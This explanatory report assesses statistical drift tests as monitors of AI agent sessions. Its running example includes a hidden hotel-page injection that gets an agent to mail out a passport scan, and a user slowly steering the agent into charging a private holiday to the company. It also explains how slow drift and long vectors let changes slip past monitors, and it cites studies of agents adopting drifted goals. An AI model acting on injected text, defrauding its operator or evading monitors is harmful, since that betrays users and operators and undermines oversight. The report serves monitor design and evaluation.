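# Drift tests on embeddings and activations as monitors of AI agent behaviour

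## What is a drift monitor for an agent session, and what must it tell apart?

A drift monitor is a program that tracks an AI agent's steps and raises an alarm when the recent ones stop resembling a sample of normal steps. It turns each step into a list of numbers and uses a statistical test to check whether the latest lists could plausibly have come from the same source as those in the normal sample, so it doesn't need a description of what an attack looks like.

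The agent is a language model with tools. It reads a message, calls a tool such as a web browser, mail client or payment service, reads the result and makes the next call, often for many steps without user input. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them into doing harm, so the people who run them want to know when something has gone wrong. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical monitor as a second frontier model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. A drift monitor is much cruder. It checks whether numbers taken from the session, such as embeddings or activations, have shifted. But these numbers also shift when a user finishes one job and starts another.

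### One session, three versions

An *agent session* is one continuous run of this kind, and its natural unit is the step. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write a step as

$$s_t = (a_t, u_t, o_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the name of the tool, $u_t$ the arguments that the agent passes to it and $o_t$ the observation, meaning whatever the tool returns. "Search hotels; Lisbon, 12 to 15 May; a list of eleven hotels" is one step. A monitor may also take in the user's messages, which this notation leaves out.

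Agent sessions are often long, and people write little of the text in them. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub, with an average of 45.6 per session. In *TraceDance* (2026), sessions with the coding agent Claude Code averaged 52.4 tool calls, while users sent an average of 5.8 messages per session. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent workloads, tool results triggered about 90% of steps. Much of the text that a monitor would measure therefore comes from files, web pages and program output.

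So a session of 50 steps is realistic, and this report uses an invented one as its running example. A company gives its staff an agent for office errands, with access to mail, a browser and the company card. An employee asks it to plan a trip to a conference in Lisbon. For 30 steps the agent looks up the programme, compares flights and reads about hotels. From step 31, the session can go three ways.

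In one version the employee says the trip can wait and asks for an expense report on last month's travel. The agent opens receipts and fills in a spreadsheet until step 50, and nothing is wrong.

In another, the hotel page the agent fetches at step 31 contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI assistant to mail the traveller's passport scan to an outside address to "confirm the reservation". The agent mails the scan and carries on.

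The gradual version has no such moment. The employee asks whether the price cap on hotels has exceptions, then asks for a room slightly above the cap, then asks the agent to split the bill so that neither half needs approval. By step 50 the agent is charging a private week at the beach to the company as conference travel. The user has steered the agent against its operator, the company that deployed it, though every message is about flights, hotels and dates.

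### From a step to an alarm

The monitor first needs a *representation*, a vector or score that stands for each step. One candidate is a *text embedding*, a vector that a separate encoder model computes from the step's text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together, so a flight search and a hotel search should be closer to each other than to a receipt for printer paper. The encoder in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) outputs 384 numbers for each text.

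A monitor can also use data from the agent's own model. As a language model processes each token (a word or a piece of one), it computes long vectors of internal values, its *activations*, layer by layer. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, take the activations at the last token before and after the model reads an outside document, and use the difference between them. This requires access to the model's internals, which many deployers lack. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, therefore recommends building monitors on the observable record and treating internal values as an optional refinement. A monitor can also track a single score per step, such as a safety classifier's estimate of whether a text is harmful.

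The monitor also needs a *reference sample*, the vectors or scores recorded under normal conditions. It can come from past sessions or from the start of the current one. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, builds a monitor for the scores of safety classifiers and freezes the sample before monitoring begins. Freezing it matters for the gradual version of the trip, because a reference that kept adding new steps would come to include the steered ones.

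The monitor then computes a statistic, one number for how far recent steps lie from the reference. *Detecting Sleeper Agents* uses about the simplest there is. It averages the reference vectors into a centre $c$, measures how far a new vector $e$ points away from that centre, and expresses the result in standard deviations of the distances found among normal texts:

$$d = 1 - \cos(e, c), \qquad z = \frac{d - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

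If normal steps lie at an average distance of $\mu = 0.30$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.05$, a step at 0.45 has $z = 3$. This score covers one text at a time, but most *drift tests* pool evidence from many steps, since a single odd step proves little.

What remains is a threshold. Xie writes the time of the alarm as

$$\tau = \inf\{t \geq 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\},$$

the first step $t$ at which the statistic $W_t$, computed from the scores $Z_1$ to $Z_t$, exceeds the threshold $b$. A low threshold shortens the *detection delay*, the number of steps between a change and its alarm, at the price of more false alarms. Leong sets the threshold by rehearsal: run 50 streams in which nothing changes, note the highest value that the statistic reaches in each, and take the 97th percentile of those maxima.

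Leong warns that the benchmark in the paper measures detection of a change in the distribution of scores, which is different from detecting a loss of accuracy. Similarly, after an alarm in an agent session, the operator knows that the vectors have changed but still has to find out why.

### Four meanings of "drift"

Part of the confusion is verbal, because researchers use "drift" for at least four different events.

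A *benign topic change*, such as the switch to the expense report, is drift in the full statistical sense because the data no longer follow the old distribution, but it is routine for the employee.

An agent can also drift without an attacker. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *goal drift* as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. For example, an agent might keep comparing hotel prices long after the savings have stopped mattering. *Persona drift* is a gradual departure from an assigned role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Researchers look for persona drift in activations and also, as *Nautilus Compass* (2026) does, in text embeddings.

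A simulated hedge fund supplies some of the clearest evidence on goal drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, to maximise profit. They then fed them messages and news that pressed for environmentally friendly investments. They measured drift by where the money went:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right).$$

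An agent scores 0 if its whole budget is in stocks that serve the assigned goal, 1 if it is all in the opposing stocks, and 0.5 if it is split evenly. Over 30 steps under pressure alone, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0 apart from small fluctuations.

The researchers then had the models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted and continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered, though only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across the wider set of experiments. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the effect depends on the setting. When Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover under pressure in a simulated emergency room,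 only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

The successor agent can be off course from its first step. A drift monitor that took its reference sample from those first steps would treat the fault as normal and have no later change to detect.

Hijacking differs from all this because an outsider causes it. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. Abdelnabi and colleagues call the result *task drift*. They count any injected instruction that the model executes, even a harmless one, because the model should never treat data as commands. Their definition depends on where an instruction came from, which a plain distance between two vectors doesn't show.

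Delay is harmful here. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that resetting a model's message history does not undo what the agent has already written to the outside world. A reset would not recall the passport scan, for example. *Adversarial steering* is the wider term for attempts, sudden or gradual, to make an agent act against its user's or operator's intent, and it includes the example of the employee with the beach holiday.

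The model behind the agent may change too. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes *version drift*, in which the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, such as its safety filters or default settings, from *product drift*, in which the provider removes the model or replaces it with another under the same name. According to research reviewed in *Silent Updates* (2026), users often get no notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its infrastructure, though a single failure could also be chance.

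Statistical tests are good at detecting silent model updates. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token from a model and compare the probabilities it assigns over time, which is enough to detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. An auditor can keep the prompt fixed, so a shift in the answers points to a change on the provider's side. In an agent session the input differs at every step, so a shift may come from the input instead. A silent update also makes any reference sample recorded before it unreliable, since every later session may then look slightly wrong.

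### When the vectors move and when the agent strays

An operator wants to know whether the agent's behaviour has changed, meaning that it no longer acts as its user and operator intend. Switching from searching for flights to filling in a spreadsheet is not such a change if the user asked for both. A drift test measures whether the representation has moved. The representation can move or stay the same whether or not the behaviour has changed.

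| | Agent still acts as intended | Agent no longer acts as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Representation moves | The employee switches to the expense report: false alarm | A hostile page, worded unlike the earlier ones, makes the agent mail out the passport scan: correct alarm |
| Representation stays put | The agent goes on planning the trip: correct silence | The employee obtains a private holiday in the vocabulary of business travel: missed attack |

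The bottom right cell is the dangerous one, and the hedge fund provides a real case close to it. Menon and colleagues found that, with an earlier and vaguer system prompt, agents often wrote messages that suggested alignment with the assigned goal while their portfolios still showed drift. Text embeddings of those messages would have shown little sign of it.

Which row a session falls in depends on what the monitor measures. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that steadily approves 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them shift in ways an attacker could exploit. A test on the approval rate would not detect this shift. The paper proposes also monitoring embeddings of the agent's written reasoning, where the shift might show. It treats a large, sustained change in these embeddings only as grounds for review, which seems right because written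 reasoning may not match the computation behind it.

### The attraction of drift tests, and how to score them

Drift tests are meant to catch unknown attacks. A trained detector learns from labelled examples, but an attacker can try something that nobody has labelled. A drift test needs only a record of normal work, and in principle it will flag anything sufficiently abnormal.

The idea works well in computer-network security. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) simulated 1,000 episodes, each with 50 steps of benign traffic followed by 150 steps of an attack drawn at random from a diverse pool. The monitor accumulated an unsupervised model's errors, which rose once the attack began. It missed no attacks, raised the alarm too early in 1.2% of episodes and took 18.5 steps on average to detect the change.

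That is a good result, but the test conditions were easier than an agent session. The attacks began abruptly and lasted 150 steps, and no episode included a legitimate change of job instead of an attack. With the hostile page at step 31, the same delay would put the alarm at about step 49, almost at the end of the session.

Measures for comparing monitors include the *detection rate*, which is the share of attacked sessions that set off an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of clean sessions that do. Some authors report false alarms per step instead. If steps were independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per step would give a clean session of 50 steps a chance of $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%, of at least one false alarm.

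Both rates depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it, the *AUROC*, summarises performance across all thresholds. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. If two attacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the attacked session scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the maximum of 1 means that every attacked session scores higher than every clean one.

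The figure depends heavily on which clean sessions the evaluator picked. If they all stick to planning trips, a drift test can score close to 1 just by responding to novelty. If the clean set is filled with expense reports instead, the same test's score may drop towards 0.5.

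## How do streaming drift tests work?

Streaming drift tests recompute their statistic after every step, and they differ mainly in how they use earlier steps. Some compare the last few steps with the reference sample and ignore anything older, while others add up evidence as the session goes on. The difference matters most for small shifts, because no short stretch of the session looks odd by itself.

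### Comparing a window with the reference

Take a monitor that tracks a safety classifier's score at each step. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of scores through their cumulative distributions. Let $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $x$, and $\hat F_w(x)$ the same share among the latest $w$ scores. The statistic is the widest gap between the two curves:

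$$D_w = \sup_x \left|\hat F_w(x) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|.$$

If 80% of the reference scores lie below 0.3 but only 35% of the last 20 do, $D_w$ is at least 0.45. At the next step, the new score replaces the oldest one in the window and the monitor recomputes $D_w$.

The KS test responds to any change in the distribution of the score, whether the scores rise, spread out or split into two clusters. It assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, but it does assume independent draws and needs a fair number of them. With a large reference and $w = 20$, a single comparison is significant at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.30$. If the score is normally distributed, a shift of one standard deviation puts the true cumulative curves up to 0.38 apart, so the test will usually detect it. A shift of half a standard deviation puts them at most 0.20 apart, and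 the test detects it roughly half the time.

Longer windows help, but they take longer to fill. Leong uses windows of 100 or 200 scores and suppresses alarms until two full windows have passed. Even the shorter window rules out alarms for the first 200 steps, so none could occur in the Lisbon session, which lasts 50.

For vectors the usual choice is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), for which a 2012 paper by Gretton and colleagues is the standard reference. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it as the largest difference between the averages of a function under two distributions, where the function may be any member of a restricted, smooth class. The monitor never has to search through these functions. It only needs a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two vectors, and the common choice is the Gaussian kernel

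$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Identical vectors have similarity 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Many users set it to the median distance between pairs of vectors, a rule of thumb known as the median heuristic. With $n$ recent vectors $x_i$ and $m$ reference vectors $y_j$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \neq j'} k(y_j,y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

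The estimate is the average similarity within the window, plus the average similarity within the reference, minus twice the average similarity between the two. Suppose any two travel steps lie one bandwidth apart, and so do any two expense-report steps. The similarity within each group is then $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$. If a travel step and an expense step lie two bandwidths apart, their similarity is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, and the estimate is $0.61 + 0.61 - 0.28 = 0.94$. If the employee had stayed with travel, all three averages would be 0.61 and the estimate would be 0.

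With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Given enough data, MMD can therefore detect any change in distribution, including one that leaves a classifier's scores unchanged. Analysts often set the test's threshold by *permutation*. They pool the two samples, then repeatedly split the pool at random and compute the statistic for each split, perhaps 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that 95% of these results fall below. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes that kernel tests differ mainly in their statistic and in how they set this threshold.

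*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the test for streams. It compares the latest block of $B$ vectors with many reference blocks of the same size, averages the results and divides by their standard deviation. By the survey's approximation, raising the alarm threshold from 3 to 4 makes the average time to a false alarm more than twenty times longer. But the test still judges each block separately, so a run of mildly unusual blocks doesn't trigger an alarm.

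### What repeated looking does to false alarms

A monitor makes a comparison at every step, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the session. With 50 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%. Overlapping windows share most of their data, so the chance is lower, but even five non-overlapping ten-step windows give a 23% chance.

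Statisticians call this the problem of *optional stopping*: someone who keeps testing until a positive result turns up will eventually get one. Leong uses it to explain why a rule that is valid for each window separately offers no protection against false alarms over a long run. Running several tests side by side also makes false alarms more likely. A monitor that uses both KS and MMD therefore has to split its allowed false alarm rate between them, and halving the significance level for each is safe regardless of how their results are related.

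Sequential methods deal with this by instead controlling the *average run length*, which is the mean number of steps before a false alarm when nothing has changed. With an average run length of 1,000, a monitor running on normal steps would raise a false alarm about once every 1,000 steps.

That sounds comfortable, but sessions are short and numerous. Xie and colleagues explain that the time to a false alarm follows roughly an exponential distribution, so the chance of one within $m$ steps is about

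$$1 - e^{-m/\text{ARL}}.$$

For $m = 50$ and an average run length (ARL) of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in a clean session is $1 - e^{-0.05}$, or about 5%. A company with 1,000 clean sessions a day would get about 49 false alarms.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) warns about the same confusion of units. Its texts average about 120 tokens, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per text requires a rate of about 0.01% per token. For sessions of 50 steps, a rate of 1% per session requires an average run length of about 5,000 steps.

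### Adding up the evidence

The oldest control charts, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories around 1930, compare each new measurement with a limit, independently of the measurements before it. This works well for detecting a large jump. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which accumulates evidence across measurements.

CUSUM needs two distributions, $f_0$ for scores before the change and $f_1$ for scores after it. Each new score $X_n$ contributes its log-likelihood ratio,

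$$\ell(X_n) = \log\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)},$$

which is positive if the score is likelier after the change and negative if it is likelier before. The monitor keeps a running total, which it never lets fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\right), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

Page's procedure raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. Without the floor at zero, a long normal stretch would push the total far below zero, and it would then take longer to reach $b$ during an attack. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) describes how Page interpreted the procedure as a series of tests, with a new test starting each time the last one ends in favour of "no change".

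For a score with variance 1 whose mean moves from 0 to $\delta$, each new score $x$ adds $\delta x - \delta^2/2$ to the running total, which can't fall below 0. With $\delta = 1$, the amount added is $x - 0.5$. If the scores before the change are 0.3, −0.8 and 0.6, the total stays at 0 for the first two and rises to 0.1 on the third. If the next scores are 1.4, 0.7 and 1.9, the total climbs to 1.0, 1.2 and 2.6, even though none of these scores would be remarkable alone.

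Xie and colleagues illustrate the method with a harder case, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500, which is too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 steps later. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the shift sooner but also raised a false alarm at step 112.

CUSUM works best on a lasting shift of about the size it was designed for. It requires $f_1$, the distribution of scores under attack, which nobody can specify for an unknown attack. An operator can guess a value for $\delta$, but too large a guess can make the test miss smaller shifts. If the true shift is $\theta$, the total changes on average by $\delta\theta - \delta^2/2$ per step, which is negative whenever $\theta$ is less than half of $\delta$. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 therefore tends to fall after a shift of 0.25, and any alarm is due to chance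 variation in the scores.

When the shift isn't known in advance, a *generalised likelihood ratio* test can try every possible shift and keep the one that fits best, or a *mixture* test can take a weighted average over them. Both need more computation because the simple recursion no longer works in general.

The *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) avoids specifying $f_1$ altogether:

$$Z_n = \lambda X_n + (1-\lambda) Z_{n-1}.$$

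With $\lambda = 0.2$, the newest score has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. When nothing has changed and the scores are independent with variance 1, the standard deviation of $Z_n$ settles at $\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)} \approx 0.33$, so a limit of three standard deviations is 1.0. A shift of 1.5 in the mean score pushes the expected value of $Z_n$ past that limit in five steps. After a shift of 0.5, the expected value levels off at 0.5, so $Z_n$ crosses the limit only when noise pushes it higher. A smaller $\lambda$ averages over more steps, which suits smaller shifts but slows the response to large ones. The chart needs a good estimate of the normal mean and variance, and it is designed to detect changes in the average.

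### How long CUSUM takes

There is a well-known limit on how fast any test can be. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, posed the problem of reacting to a change as one of optimal stopping and found simple rules that solve it approximately. As *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts, Lorden considered every procedure with an average run length of at least $\gamma$ and compared their delays in the worst case, with the change at the least convenient moment. For large $\gamma$, the smallest achievable delay is about

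$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D(f_1 \| f_0)}, \qquad D(f_1\|f_0) = \int f_1(x)\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx,$$

and CUSUM with the threshold $b = \ln\gamma$ attains it. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that a CUSUM tuned to the right run length is exactly optimal by this criterion.

The quantity $D$ is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. It measures the average evidence, in units called nats, that one observation gives for $f_1$ over $f_0$ when $f_1$ is true. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 steps, the monitor must accumulate $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats before it raises an alarm. Each step after the change adds $D$ nats on average, so detection takes about $6.9/D$ steps.

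For a score with variance 1 that shifts by $\delta$, the divergence is $\delta^2/2$, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. The last column of the table uses a finer approximation, explained below.

| Shift, in standard deviations | KL divergence, in nats | Delay by Lorden's formula, in steps | Delay by a finer approximation, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 31 |
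| 0.25 | 0.031 | 221 | 83 |

Lorden's formula is asymptotic, which means that it becomes accurate only as the average run length grows without limit. At 1,000 steps it overstates the delay for small shifts. The reason is that the threshold $\ln 1{,}000$ is stricter than it needs to be. For a shift of 0.25 the real average run length at that threshold is above 30,000. Treating the CUSUM total as a continuous random walk (a Brownian motion) gives closer values,

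$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^b - b - 1}{D}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{b - 1 + e^{-b}}{D},$$

and solving the left-hand equation for the $b$ that gives a run length of 1,000 produces the last column of the table.

In the Lisbon session, the change comes at step 31, which leaves 20 steps to detect it. By either calculation, a shift of one standard deviation would set off the alarm in time on average, but a shift of half a standard deviation would not. These delays also assume that the operator knows $f_0$ and $f_1$ exactly. Itkin proves that any score other than the log-likelihood ratio or a rescaled version of it accumulates evidence more slowly, and that the delay grows in proportion, so a score that captures half the available divergence takes about twice as long.

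Making false alarms much rarer adds little to the detection delay. Raising the average run length $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 5,000 increases $\ln\gamma$ from 6.9 to 8.5, so by Lorden's formula the delay for a shift of half a standard deviation goes from 55 steps to 68. An operator with a slow detector should therefore look for a better score before lowering the threshold.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

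An average run length only limits how often false alarms occur. Betting tests can keep the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below a chosen level $\alpha$, however often the operator checks.

The monitor starts with an imaginary 1 dollar and bets that the scores are higher than normal. If $T_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $\mu_0$ its normal mean, the money grows or shrinks according to

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left(1 + \lambda_t (T_t - \mu_0)\right),$$

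where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, fixed before the score arrives. If nothing has changed, the game is fair and no betting strategy makes money on average. *Ville's inequality* then says that the chance of the wealth ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the monitor raises the alarm at 20 dollars.

Suppose normal scores average 0.2 and the bet is $\lambda = 2$. A score of 0.1 multiplies the money by 0.8, and a score of 0.5 multiplies it by 1.6. If the money starts at 1 dollar, six scores of 0.5 in a row raise it to about 17 dollars, just below the alarm threshold. A seventh raises it to about 27 dollars and sets off the alarm.

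This game needs the right value for $\mu_0$ and scores within known limits, so that the wealth can't go negative, but it doesn't need the scores' distribution. Leong points out that the paper's own evaluation estimated $\mu_0$ from 500 scores, while the guarantee requires the true mean. If the true mean is a little above the estimate, a cautious bettor's wealth will slowly grow even when the sessions are normal.

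A late change is also a problem, because by step 31 the monitor has usually lost part of its stake and has to win it back first. Lorden's 1971 paper offers a remedy, summarized in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, which is to start a new test at every observation and raise the alarm as soon as any of them rejects. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$, the combined procedure has an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$. It no longer bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, because a procedure that keeps starting new tests will eventually raise one.

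*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops this idea into a general framework that assumes no particular family of distributions. Its guarantees hold at finite sample sizes, unlike Lorden's formula. If the attack is unknown, the monitor can split its money among several betting strategies, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes, though some of the money inevitably goes to strategies that don't win.

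### A reference that stays or one that moves

The reference for any of these tests can stay frozen, or it can update by taking in new steps and dropping old ones.

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, built the best-known updating method, ADWIN. It keeps a window of recent scores that grows while they look stable. After each new score, the algorithm considers ways of cutting the window into an older part of $n_0$ scores and a newer part of $n_1$, and compares the two averages. For independent scores between 0 and 1, it discards the older part if the averages differ by more than

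$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1},$$

where $n = n_0 + n_1$ and $\delta$ is here the permitted false-alarm rate. The operator doesn't have to guess in advance how long the window should be, and the paper proves bounds on both false alarms and misses. The bound on false alarms holds at each step, so the risk still adds up over a session.

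ADWIN works well for long streams and for changes in the average, but poorly for a single short session. In the Lisbon example, the cut after step 30 leaves 30 older scores and 20 newer ones. With $\delta = 0.05$, this gives $m = 12$ and $\varepsilon = 0.59$, so the average score would have to jump from, say, 0.1 to 0.7 for ADWIN to detect a change.

Streaming drift tests were designed to help keep models accurate as the world changes. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 papers with this aim, on drifting streams of text such as news and social media posts. Systems in this field deliberately discard old data, which a security monitor may need to keep.

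If a score rises by 0.02 standard deviations per step, a test that compares the last ten steps with the ten before them always finds an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which noise easily hides. Compared with a frozen reference, the latest score is a full standard deviation off after 50 steps. A frozen reference is therefore better at detecting gradual steering, and an attacker who knows that the reference updates can steer slowly enough to avoid detection.

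The expense report favours an updating reference instead. A frozen reference made of travel steps keeps the statistic high until the end of the session, while an updating one may raise one alarm and then let the statistic fall as receipts fill the window. Frozen references also become outdated. Xie cites work suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate for groups of agents that learn, drift or face inputs that adapt to them. One compromise is to freeze the reference during a session and renew it between sessions, using records that someone has checked.

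### Steps that depend on one another

Most of the guarantees above assume that the scores are independent, but the steps of a session depend on earlier ones. For example, a hotel search leads to a hotel page, and each result stays in the agent's context and affects what it does next. Xie argues that even *exchangeability*, the weaker assumption that the order of the data carries no information, is hard to justify for language models that use tools and converse over many turns.

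When successive scores are correlated, the monitor has less data than it appears to have. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the average of 30 scores is about as precise as the average of 10 independent ones. A test that assumes independence underestimates the noise in that average by a factor of about 1.7.

A permutation test can flag normal behaviour as drift when similar steps occur in runs. Suppose the reference sample contains a mixture of programme, flight and hotel steps, and the latest window holds ten hotel pages in a row. Random splits of the pool almost always produce mixed windows, so ten hotel pages look extreme, even though it is normal to look at hotels for a while when planning a trip.

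The theory extends to dependent data. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery*, Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that CUSUM remains asymptotically optimal, under certain conditions, if each likelihood ratio is conditioned on all earlier observations. The delay formula stays the same, except that a long-run rate of evidence replaces the KL divergence. But to use this result, an operator would need the probability of each step given the whole session so far, both with and without an attack. The simple recursion also generally fails, so Lai proposed searching only a limited window of possible change points to keep the computation manageable.

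Corrections for correlation can also be inaccurate in short runs. In Itkin's study of individual tokens, the asymptotic correction overshot about tenfold because detection happened before the correlated scores averaged out. Betting tests handle correlation better in principle, since they require the *expected* next score to equal $\mu_0$ whatever has happened so far, rather than requiring independent scores. But this condition can fail even without drift, for example when a payment page normally scores higher than a flight search and the agent's earlier steps show that a payment is coming.

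The most practical way to account for dependence within a session is a rehearsal like Leong's, with recorded clean sessions as the streams. Setting the threshold from the peak of each whole session preserves that dependence. If 99 recorded sessions and one new clean session are exchangeable, the chance that the new one has the highest peak is at most 1 in 100, regardless of the dependence within each session. The new session must therefore be the same kind of session as the recorded ones. The estimate is also rough when there are few recordings. With 50 streams, a threshold at the 97th percentile depends on the second- and third-highest peaks.

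### Why long vectors hide small shifts

A vector with thousands of entries brings far more noise into a drift test than a single score does, though it also seems to give the test more information. If vectors have 384 independent entries, each with variance 1, the squared distance between two of them averages 768 and typically varies by about 55 from pair to pair. When one entry shifts by a full standard deviation, the average squared distance between old and new vectors rises by only 1.

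Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise, but a session has few steps to average over. Suppose a test compares the mean of 20 recent vectors with the mean of 20 reference vectors, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per comparison. If each vector has one entry, the test has a 50% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.5 standard deviations. For the same chance of detection, the total distance between the two means must be about 2.1 standard deviations with 384 entries and about 3.9 with 4,096. The required distance grows with the fourth root of the number of entries, because every entry adds noise whether or not it has changed.

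MMD has this problem too. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that the *power* of kernel tests, meaning their chance of detecting a real difference, falls polynomially with the number of dimensions in a fair comparison, where the overall difference between the two distributions stays fixed. This corrects a belief that kernel tests behave well in high dimensions. Estimating the MMD accurately may be no harder with long vectors, but telling whether it differs from zero is harder because the true value shrinks as dimensions are added.

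The Gaussian kernel also loses much of its generality when nearly all distances are about the same. It then behaves almost like a linear function of squared distance, so MMD with the median bandwidth mostly compares means. A change in the spread or shape of the vectors may barely affect the result. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still described the behaviour of such tests in this setting as largely unexplored.

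A drift test can train a classifier to tell recent vectors from reference vectors. But a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any 40 vectors in 384 dimensions, even if they were assigned to the two groups at random. Perfect separation is therefore evidence of drift only if it holds on vectors the classifier wasn't trained on.

These calculations are somewhat pessimistic for real embeddings, because their entries are correlated and so vary in fewer independent ways than the vector's length suggests. Operators can therefore project the vectors onto the few dozen directions in which normal steps vary most. This reduces noise but discards any change outside those directions. An operator who knows the right direction can instead reduce each vector to a single score and get the delays in the table. However, choosing that direction requires some idea of what an attack will look like, and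 drift tests are attractive because they otherwise don't require one.

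## How small a change can a test catch within one session?

The delays calculated so far assume the operator knows how the score behaves before and after the change. With real classifiers and agents, the tests usually take longer, and in the Lisbon session they have only 20 steps to catch the change.

### Sudden shifts in a safety classifier's scores

Leong ran the KS test on the scores of four safety classifiers. Two of them, a fine-tuned DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models with 86 million parameters each. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are generative models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted prompts of one of five kinds: paraphrased harmful requests, requests rewritten in Singlish, requests buried in long harmless text, real jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), and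 requests ending in a string of tokens that an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier. Leong tested each classifier on each kind of shift with 20 random seeds and with windows of 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 runs.

A run counted as a success if the monitor raised an alarm only after the shift and raised none on a parallel stream of harmless prompts. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It never missed a shift altogether. In the other 106 runs, it raised an alarm before the shift, on the harmless stream, or both.

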